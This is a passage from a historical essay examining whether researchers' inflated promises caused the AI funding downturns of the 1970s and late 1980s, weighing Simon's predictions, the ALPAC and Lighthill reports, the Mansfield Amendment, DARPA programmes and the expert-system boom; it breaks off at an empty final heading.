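# Did hype and broken promises cause the AI winters?

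## What does the story claim, and how much did early researchers promise?

An AI winter is a period when artificial intelligence (AI) attracts much less funding and interest. Histories of the field usually list two, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s or later. The name came from AI researchers, who used it at a 1984 panel to warn one another about what might be coming.

The usual explanation for the AI winters, called the hype thesis, is that researchers promised too much, delivered too little, and lost support as a result. Commentators often apply it to today's AI, reasoning that big promises have ended badly twice already. But the thesis is a claim about why particular funders made particular decisions, and historians dispute it. Thomas Haigh, for example, denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s.

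AI began as an organised field in the summer of 1956, when ten young scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They worked on the assumption that people could describe learning, and every other part of intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. In symbolic AI, the approach that soon dominated, programmers wrote explicit rules, and the computer applied them to symbols that stood for chess positions, logical formulas or words. An early success was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs by trial and error, using rules of thumb to narrow the search. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from a standard work of mathematical logic.

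The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in the early 1970s) was the primary funder of American AI into the 1980s, according to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018). The US Department of Defense had set it up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. Other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation and NASA, supported work that suited their own missions, according to a National Academies Press case study of federal funding. Marvin Minsky, who started the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with John McCarthy, recalled in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* (1983) that the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider went to Washington around 1963 to fund computer research from ARPA. For MIT, this began "a golden age of financial support", and for a decade the laboratory followed whatever scientific directions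 its members thought best. By the mid-1960s there were three principal laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. With funding this concentrated, a change of mind among a few ARPA officials would immediately affect the biggest groups in the country.

### Crevier's account

Much of the hype thesis as people now tell it goes back to Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993). According to Publishers Weekly's review, Crevier was himself an engineering professor and AI entrepreneur who expected computers to reason with common sense by about 2020.

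According to Crevier, the founders' forecasts in the 1960s far exceeded what their programs could do. The experiments were fun to watch, but the techniques worked only on carefully simplified problems in narrow areas. At the end of the 1970s, the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". The older researchers slowly accepted that their schedule had been wrong, and some later warned younger colleagues not to claim too much.

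Crevier relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec to link the forecasts to the money. Moravec said researchers had been "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to ARPA were much too optimistic, he said, and the results fell well short. When they applied for more money, they felt unable to promise less than the last time, so they promised more. This pressure would lead even researchers who privately knew better to write a less honest proposal after each disappointing project. According to Moravec, people at DARPA eventually felt duped and decided that some researchers "were going to be taught a lesson", and contracts worth two million dollars a year shrank to almost nothing.

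Moravec's vivid account is one man's recollection, given about two decades after the events. The part about the lesson is even weaker evidence, because he was reporting what unnamed people at DARPA had said.

A better-placed witness gives the ratchet some support. Patrick Winston, who took over the MIT laboratory in the early 1970s, told *Fortune* in 1982 that AI researchers had once been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". His wording is close to Moravec's and predates Crevier's book by eleven years. But Winston placed the exaggeration in "the days when it was difficult to get funding for AI". In his version, the shortage of money came first and drove the promises up, which is nearly the reverse of the hype thesis. Both accounts could be true of different periods, but neither Winston nor Moravec gave dates that would settle it.

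Minsky, who had run the same laboratory before Winston, gave yet another account of the change. He wrote that ARPA's mood shifted in the early 1970s, "perhaps because we hadn't found another brilliant youngster" to take a turn running the programme in Washington. ARPA, he recalled, became harder to deal with and even tried to influence what the laboratory proposed. His account does not mention broken promises, but he had an obvious interest in leaving them out, and he warned in the same essay that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's".

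Most later accounts keep Crevier's outline but state as fact what he posed as questions. The field's best-known textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers the years to 1969 under the heading "Early enthusiasm, great expectations", then describes cancelled projects and critical reports under "A dose of reality". Reference works present the whole history as a cycle of hype, disappointment and cuts, with Moravec's words as the evidence. Garvey is the most blunt, writing that when the promised machines did not appear, ARPA "sobered up and began to cut AI funding".

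The hype thesis needs four things to be true:

- researchers' promises were inflated;
- their results fell short of those promises;
- funders noticed, and felt misled;
- funders cut the money for that reason.

People who tell the story tend to prove the first two claims and assume the rest. But a government can cut a research budget because of a new law, a war, or a new official with other interests, even in a year when researchers have embarrassed themselves. So the last two claims need separate evidence from the funders' side. Whether researchers inflated their promises is the easiest part to check, because the forecasts are in print.

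### The famous predictions

Simon made the most famous predictions in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. His audience was the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to improve military and business decisions. He had written the speech with Newell, and the society's journal published it early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out. He also predicted that in that time a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that another would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology, he said, would by then take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs.

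Simon went further but gave no date. He said there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle the full range of problems that human minds had tackled.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon at length, including cautions that most retellings omit. Simon conceded that his claims were "very strong assertions" and that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". His evidence was modest: a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, the theorem-prover, a fair checkers player, and a machine that designed small electric motors. The audience could therefore see how far he was extrapolating. The extrapolation was still enormous, and the chess date was wrong by thirty years, since Garry Kasparov did not lose a six-game match to IBM's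 Deep Blue until 1997.

Colleagues objected immediately. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in the same journal with *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), which offers forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Bellman thought the predictions were magnificent but not scientific writing. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell took the charge to be that their forecasts were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". They held that staying silent would have been irresponsible, because they judged these developments to be only a decade away and wanted intellectual leaders to start thinking about them.

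Simon never retracted the chess prediction. When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to him in 1998 to ask for its source, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

Garvey treats these claims as promises, in the philosopher's sense of statements that commit the speaker to a course of action, and argues that they drew the newly formed ARPA into funding AI. The timing makes the funding claim hard to accept as it stands. ARPA did not exist in November 1957, and by Minsky's account the large sums reached MIT only after Licklider moved to Washington, some six years later. Simon and Newell called their claims "predictions", addressed them to a learned society and asked for no money. A reader may fairly think the predictions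 reckless, but they did not tell a sponsor what a grant would buy.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the harsher charge that AI's leaders had also inflated their results. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared the 1957 predictions with the programs that existed eight years later and found a recurring pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would provide the problem-solving power they still needed, but in October 1960 their chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, forecast in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not.

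Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-director at MIT, replied furiously in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He granted that "many people have said many silly things" about AI but denied that Simon was one of them. Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding the chess program's weakness, yet Dreyfus's own evidence for that weakness was an article in which Newell, Shaw and Simon called the play of such programs "mediocre". Papert added that the program the child beat still had bugs, and that a newer one had since beaten Dreyfus. Papert was defending friends, but the quotation supports him on whether Simon hid the weakness. Even Dreyfus praised Newell for admitting in a 1962 paper that most of the problems in organising such programs were unsolved. An official who read the leaders' fairly candid technical papers could therefore have discounted their wild forecasts.

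Another often-repeated forecast of Simon's is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced this and other old forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust new ones. Simon was discussing which jobs people would keep, and he based his answer on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. He expected people to keep work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant machines with general human-level intelligence.

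The context qualifies Simon's forecast about employment but not his technical claim, because comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even if machines are better at everything. Simon wrote that the machines would be *capable* of any work, and by 1980 they were not. Still, a reader who sees the sentence alone will picture a world without human workers, which Simon explicitly did not expect. His friend Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, repeats the sentence without the context in the chapter *Herbert Simon* of *This Could Be Important*. She suggests there that critics who spoke of AI's "failed promises" may have had Simon's claims in mind.

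The most extravagant quotation of the period is also the least reliable. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would be as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years, and "at genius level" a few months later. Other researchers supposedly thought this timetable a little hopeful and estimated fifteen years.

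Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and decades later still called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, told McCorduck that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place and that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. Other errors are visible in the article itself. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald". He also thought that Shakey, suitably equipped, could explore the moon alone for months, although according to Crevier it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

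In 1967, Minsky himself wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so the *Life* article isn't needed to show that he was over-optimistic.

### What everyone else expected

Simon and Minsky were leaders of the field, and they were unusually willing to date their predictions. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications don't forecast how fast the field would progress. The collection of dated predictions he examined includes only five made before 1971 by the first generation of AI scientists. Sceptics may have had less reason to write down their forecasts. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, compared AI in 1963 to drilling for oil on a hunch, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances from rule-of-thumb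 programs over the next ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from attempts to imitate nerve cells.

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how much hype the best-known quotations show. That seems right, though people exaggerate it less with Simon's quotations than with Minsky's supposed one.

Only one survey from the period asked a larger group. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field gave their estimates of when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

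| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The median respondent expected human-level machines some time between 1992 and 2022, and the largest group expected them later than that. These forecasts were not extravagant overall, although a quarter of respondents were still very optimistic. But by 1972, when the survey was taken, researchers had been through fifteen years of unexpected difficulty, and Muehlhauser found wide agreement among historians that most of them were becoming less optimistic around then. Researchers asked the same question in 1960 might have given much shorter estimates.

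Some of the most prominent people in AI did make inflated forecasts in public for years. But the printed record does not contain promises in ARPA proposals like those Moravec described. Simon spoke at a dinner, and Darrach was writing for a picture magazine. The evidence of exaggeration in the proposals themselves comes from Moravec's and Winston's recollections.

Licklider, the first official to fund AI on a large scale, had made forecasts himself. In 1960, before going to ARPA, he published a paper on how people and computers might work together. It cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would have to think as partners, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". The officials who followed him included Ivan Sutherland and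 Larry Roberts, whom Minsky counted among his laboratory's recent former students. Men like these knew roughly what they were funding, so if researchers misled anyone at ARPA, it was more likely the officials who came after them.

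## Did broken promises cause the funding cuts of the 1970s?

The "first AI winter" was a set of separate decisions by funders in two countries. American agencies gave up on machine translation in the mid-1960s. Britain's Science Research Council (SRC) lost confidence in basic AI research in 1973, and ARPA became stricter with its funding from 1969. Broken promises explain the loss of support for machine translation fairly well, the British cuts partly, and the changes at ARPA least.

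### Machine translation

From the mid-1950s the US government paid for programs meant to translate Russian documents into English. In 1963 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the CIA asked for outside advice on this work. The resulting Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, published its findings in the National Academy of Sciences report *Language and Machines* (1966).

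The research could be justified as an intellectual challenge relevant to the agencies' work, or as a way to save money or meet an operational need. The committee chose to judge it by the second standard, because the agencies had mostly been funding it for practical reasons.

The programs did badly by that standard, the machine translation historian John Hutchins writes in *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996). After eight years of work at Georgetown University, people still had to correct the project's output, and the corrected text cost more than an ordinary translation. The Air Force's translation system took 109 days to return documents, while outside contractors took at least 65. People also read raw machine output at about half the normal speed, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

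It also compared recent output with sentences from a public demonstration in 1954, which were easier to read. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins thinks the comparison was unfair, because the 1954 program handled only a small set of prepared sentences. But that limit also explains how the demonstration could mislead a sponsor.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years. This is close to what the hype thesis describes, since early results raised hopes, sponsors asked for a review, and the money stopped because the work had fallen short.

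Even here, disappointment was only part of the reason. The government had plenty of translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. The committee wrote that its attitude might be different "if there were some pressing need for machine translation". If translators had been scarce, the same mediocre programs might have kept their funding. Some of the decline also came before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown received no funding after 1963. But Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

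Pierce also wanted research on language to continue. The Academy's reviewers feared that readers would take the report as a reason to end funding for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. At their request, Pierce described what the field needed and recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on it. By the committee's count, the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, or $2 million a year. Hutchins puts the true figure for American translation research nearer $12–13 million. Pierce was asking for more money each year for the underlying science than the agencies had been spending on machine translation.

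### Britain and the Lighthill report

The SRC, the main funder of science in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill read and corresponded for two months, and the SRC published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

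Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** programs that replace people at a specific task, such as recognising printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** models that psychologists and biologists can test against data on brains and behaviour.
- **B, the bridge between them, or "building robots":** machines and programs that imitate human abilities such as solving puzzles or stacking blocks, without doing a useful job.

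He found respectable progress in A and C, though less than researchers had hoped. He thought B was failing, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. The main technical obstacle was what he called the combinatorial explosion. As a program stores more knowledge, the number of ways to combine the items grows so fast that a method that works on a table-top of blocks becomes useless in a larger world. Programs did well only when people had built in a lot of detailed knowledge of one subject.

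Lighthill also complained directly about promises, writing that no part of the field had made discoveries that "produced the major impact that was then promised". He said most researchers had expected too much and were embarrassed by published predictions that went even further. He considered judging the field only by its achievements, but decided that some comparison with the forecasts was fair because scientists were still making wild ones. In 1972, respected researchers had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

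This is much better evidence for the hype thesis than Moravec's recollections of ARPA, because an adviser to a funder wrote at the time that inflated predictions were a reason to judge the field harshly. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, wrote in 2025 that the SRC itself was worried by the early 1970s that British AI "wasn't delivering the promised results", but he does not quote an SRC document to support this.

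The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers and found other motives. In *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), he shows that the SRC steered Lighthill early on, although it presented the report as independent. Agar also argues that Lighthill was applying a principle he had held all his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. If so, Lighthill would probably have disliked category B even without any promises from its researchers.

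The principle fits Lighthill's approval of category A better than his approval of C, which he described as the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake. In both A and C, experts from an established discipline could check the results. Engineers could test an automatic system and psychologists could test a model of memory, but researchers in B had no outside experts to judge their work.

There was also a quarrel at Edinburgh, the leading British centre, where Donald Michie directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. The psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins joined him in 1967, but Gregory left in 1970, and those who remained fell out over administrative work and access to computers. According to Bushell, the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department. Meanwhile, Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for expensive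 American computers, and the SRC seems to have been concerned about the cost. James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote in 1982 that Edinburgh's publicity and its concentration on research also made it enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads.

Haigh goes further, writing that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. He cites Agar, but in his own summary Agar describes only a "preliminary steer". The published report doesn't show whether Haigh is right, because Lighthill removed his specific comments on British research before it appeared. Agar did find in the papers that Michie had described the field in almost the same way as Lighthill, as two large areas with a bridge between them, in a report to the SRC in the mid-1960s. He sees an irony in this, since Lighthill's categories must have come from Michie's report directly or indirectly.

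The replies were similarly divided. Longuet-Higgins and the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham sided with Lighthill. Michie defended the Edinburgh work and asked for more money for computers. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, said that B should stand for basic research, because it aimed to find the general mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour.

John McCarthy, by then at Stanford, made the same objection in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*. He wrote that Lighthill's scheme had no place for what should be AI's main scientific work, the study of problem-solving itself, whether by a person, an animal or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require any player, human or machine, to look ahead. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually used rules of thumb to reduce it.

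McCarthy nevertheless conceded that some researchers had promised too much. They had believed they had found a general scheme for intelligence and had published predictions with dates based on it, but "regrettably they were mistaken". He wished they would state their hopes "in a more guarded form". He considered AI only moderately successful so far, progressing faster than most social sciences but slower than many physical sciences.

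Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the Lighthill report, though he gives no figures. According to a historical note published with the online text of the report, a loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, but AI research continued. Lighthill had made no costed recommendations.

Broken promises were therefore part of the British case, because Lighthill used them as an argument and McCarthy admitted some of them. But the SRC also faced a divided laboratory and requests for costly computers, and it had chosen Lighthill, who distrusted research without a clear application, to judge the field. If researchers had promised less, he would have had one fewer argument, but his others would have remained.

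### The law that changed military research

In the United States, the main alternative to the hype thesis is that a law caused the cuts. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over universities. According to Physics Today, Senator Mike Mansfield objected that the Pentagon had spent $400 million in a year on research outside its mission. Pentagon officials replied that this was their total for fairly basic research, and that much of it related to military needs.

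The result was the Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969). It barred the Pentagon from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress passed it on 19 November 1969, more than three years before the Lighthill report appeared. Accounts of the AI winter often date the restriction to 1973, as does Haigh, who does not name a law and may have a later restriction in mind. The year after the amendment, *Public Law 91-441* (U.S. Congress, 1970) required only a "potential relationship" to a military function as a condition for paying contractors for their own independent research.

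The amendment applied to every science. In June 1970 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the first results in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*. The Army dropped mathematical theory, the Navy dropped a study of tooth decay, and the Air Force stopped supporting 26 projects in nuclear physics. Officials cut this funding because they could not connect the work to a military task, whether or not the researchers had kept their promises.

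However, the same audit makes it hard to blame the amendment for any sudden cut in AI funding. The Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of the roughly 6,600 projects the Pentagon reviewed, and those 434 accounted for only about 2% of that year's basic research money. ARPA disqualified none. Its managers had to write down a possible military use for each project, and the auditors found that ARPA interpreted the law more broadly than the armed services did. Officials in the services admitted that almost any research could pass "by use of the proper phrases".

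If the law affected AI, it probably did so more slowly, by changing what officials had to ask for. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes such a change under Larry Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969. Roberts created a formal AI programme with its own line in the budget, which brought more scrutiny from the Pentagon and Congress. He and his successors had to justify the research by its immediate military usefulness. Researchers who had been free to follow their own ideas had to write interim reports and show tangible results. This fits Minsky's recollection that ARPA became harder to deal with in the early 1970s.

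But the same National Research Council account says that ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's story of contracts shrinking to almost nothing, though both could be right if one laboratory lost heavily while others gained. Moravec relied on memory, and the Council relied mostly on published accounts and interviews and drew little from agency files, so neither account is a budget record.

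### The speech programme

The best American candidate for a cut caused by disappointment is Speech Understanding Research, which ran from 1971 to 1976. It aimed to build a computer that could understand continuous speech, without pauses between words. Roberts started it against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee and committed $3 million a year for five years, intending to continue for another five.

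In this case the funder was more ambitious than the researchers, contrary to the usual story that researchers made bigger promises to win contracts. According to the National Research Council, Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject.

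Several groups built systems, and Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the agreed goals and may have exceeded them. Another system, from the Stanford Research Institute and the System Development Corporation, was never tested. Nobody had settled the details of the testing when the programme began, so researchers and officials could disagree about whether the results met its goals. Some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency did not continue it for a second five years.

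It is uncertain whether that belief caused the decision. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel on a possible AI winter. An audience member there said that people had perceived the programme as a failure and that severe cuts in speech research followed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA instead thought officials had "sacrificed" the programme to newer projects they wanted to fund, and he added that "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact".

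Ohlander said he had not been there and was repeating what others told him. He was also a DARPA official reassuring researchers that the same thing would not happen again, so he had a reason to play down any judgement that they had failed. Still, he and the National Research Council agree that most of the agency's AI funding survived. The two explanations for the end of the speech work are compatible, since a manager who needs money for a new project will naturally look first to one with disputed results.

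Carnegie Mellon's speech research turned out to be valuable. Two graduate students there, James and Janet Baker, used statistics to predict which words would follow one another, and later founded Dragon Systems, which sold dictation software. DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984. The managers who saw a failure in 1976 may have been right about the tests, but any who thought the approach had no future were mistaken.

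### Was there a winter at all?

Haigh's answer is no, at least for the field as a whole. In his column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), he looks beyond the famous laboratories to SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. During what should have been the worst part of the winter, SIGART's membership grew about 23% a year, from 1,241 when the Lighthill report came out in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978.

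Computing in general was expanding, but much more slowly. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year. SIGART grew by about 21% a year over the same period, and its membership had already roughly doubled by 1973. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s.

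These figures are strong evidence against a general loss of interest, but weak evidence about funding. A student or an engineer could join SIGART without holding a grant, and the group's bulletin described many people in the field as researchers from elsewhere who thought AI might be relevant to them. The word count is even weaker evidence on funding, because a book attacking AI uses the phrase as often as one praising it. Testing the funding claim would require yearly figures for AI grants, which Haigh does not provide.

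He also concedes that people at the most visible laboratories may have suffered. Any slowdown in ARPA funding would have hurt those few places most, while AI was spreading to other universities. Researchers and graduates of the famous laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so histories could easily describe a bad decade at Stanford or MIT as a bad decade for the whole field.

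## Did hype cause the collapse of the late 1980s?

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh calls the downturn of the late 1980s "the real AI winter", a two-decade slump that began when a government-funded bubble burst. Hype probably did more damage here than in the 1970s, because it led companies to buy AI software that they then couldn't profit from. But better general-purpose computers would have ruined the makers of specialised AI machines anyway, and DARPA changed its leadership and priorities.

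### What the companies were selling

The boom's main product was the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement on a narrow task. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Simon, did the most to develop and promote the idea. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist and turned the answers into if-then rules. Software called the inference engine found the rules that fitted a case and chained their conclusions together. When the program got a test case wrong, the engineer followed the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the specialist how to fix it.

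*Machinery of the Mind* (Johnson, 1984) quotes a rule from Mycin, a program that diagnosed blood infections. If the patient had a certain type of infection, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was "suggestive evidence" for one particular organism. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

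The best advertisement for this claim was XCON, also known as R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It took a customer's order for a VAX computer and worked out the configuration the factory should build. The first version had 480 rules. Textbooks and magazines of the time reported that it replaced a long review and cut months from delivery times.

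Digital claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives $40 million for XCON alone in 1986. Some popular accounts give $40 million as the total over six years. The yearly figure has better support, though Digital had reason to overstate the savings.

XCON was also exceptional. According to Russell and Norvig, the chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year. That is a useful but modest average of about $100,000 per system.

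The sales talk was much grander. In 1984 Johnson visited the annual convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. Attendance had grown from about 800 in 1980 to more than 3,000, and two-thirds of the visitors were not from universities. The makers of one programming tool wrote in their brochure, "We've built a better brain." They added that expert systems "don't get sick, resign, or take early retirement". IBM, Xerox and Digital made more cautious claims.

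Johnson pointed out how little these programs understood. Mycin had no model of the human body, and Prospector, which advised geologists on where to find minerals, had no concept of sedimentation. But a customer who wanted help with blood tests or drill bits might not care.

This hype was different from Simon's in 1957. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products, with human-level AI still a distant prospect. The forecasts he examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from the growing power of computers and had little to do with expert systems.

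His conclusion fits the commercial market better than it fits government programmes. In the main history of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman say the initiative's planners imagined a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human".

### How fear of Japan helped to pay for it

Private investors backed many of the new companies, but governments also spent heavily. Garvey argues that by the 1970s funders no longer believed AI researchers' promises, so Feigenbaum instead warned them that Japan would build intelligent computers if America did not.

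Japan announced its Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in 1981. The plan, which drew loosely on Feigenbaum's work, was to spend ten years and $500 million on new computers and AI software. In a keynote speech there, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

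In 1983 Feigenbaum and McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could become the world's dominant industrial power and leave the United States as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted the United States to respond with a large national project. Garvey finds this ironic, because the Japanese project was organised around basic research and included no plans for commercial products.

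Several governments responded anyway, at much greater expense:

| Programme | Run by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $500 million over ten years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | DARPA | About $1 billion over ten years |
| Alvey | Britain | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |

The three Western programmes together cost about six times as much as the project that had alarmed their sponsors, although they also paid for microchips and other computing research. American companies also set up their own research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation.

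It is hard to say how much of this was Feigenbaum's doing. In a 2007 interview he said the book had won over congressional staff and "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing, but he was describing his own success more than twenty years later. Americans were also worried about Japanese cars and electronics before the book came out.

Promises had also continued. According to Haigh, Congress was told that Strategic Computing would lead directly to military applications. DARPA planned to combine expert systems, computer vision and language understanding in military systems, with a self-driving vehicle as a test case. The agency assumed that existing techniques were ready for large-scale use and mostly needed faster computers.

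In this case the funder was making promises too, whereas in the hype thesis researchers mislead a funder. Roger Schank, a Yale researcher who had founded an AI company, said in 1984 that an ARPA representative had complained to him of having more research money than researchers to spend it on.

### What researchers feared in 1984

Schank told this story at the Austin convention, on the panel that made the term "AI winter" known. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, began by imagining a worst case in which Strategic Computing would collapse within five years because its vehicles "fail to roll". Japan would give up on computing, every start-up would fail and the big companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared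 would follow a nuclear war.

Many retellings leave out his next remark, that he did not think this scenario, or even a milder version, was very likely. He wanted researchers to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

Schank was gloomier. He admitted that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he had not. But he thought the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant" to what would happen next, because the opinions that mattered were those of big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and some of the new staff had done little more than read a book. When these groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense. He said this could happen even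 if the technology worked but took longer than expected.

John McDermott, the designer of XCON, questioned whether disappointment would cost researchers their funding at all. He went through four things that customers might get wrong:

- what tasks AI programs could do;
- how much training people needed to build them;
- how many projects would succeed;
- how often a finished system would make mistakes.

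He thought that in each case disappointed customers would learn more about the technology and carry on, as long as some projects were useful. This is the best objection anyone on the panel made to the hype thesis. It questions whether disappointment leads to collapse, which later histories tend to assume.

The audience was less sure. One person asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON and said, "I don't see any." McDermott named several, but he did not know how much money the ones outside Digital were saving. Another audience member warned that companies with barely trained staff did have high hopes, and that this could affect research funding.

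Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among the companies that sold Lisp machines and expert systems. He thought the government would keep paying, and might pay more. The shakeout happened as he expected, but his own agency did not keep up its funding.

Later writers tell a neater story about the meeting. In 2014 an online encyclopedia article, *AI winter*, said that Schank and Minsky had given a warning there, and described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from AI researchers to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. *AI Winter* (2021), a printed encyclopedia entry, attributes the term to Minsky and Schank, and the idea of the chain reaction to Crevier. INDIAai's *Exploring the impact of AI winter in AI history* repeats the warning and blames the winter on developers who "made promises too good to be true".

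The transcript published by McDermott and colleagues does not support this account of the panel. Minsky was not on the panel, and nobody on it described that chain reaction. Crevier may have drawn on something said elsewhere. Minsky was at the convention, where Johnson saw him teaching, and *Fortune* paired him with Schank that year as a critic of expert systems. Still, the two versions give different causes. The chain reaction starts with a change of mood among researchers and reaches funders through the press, whereas Schank thought the trouble would start with customers who had tried to use AI and failed.

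### Why the boom ended

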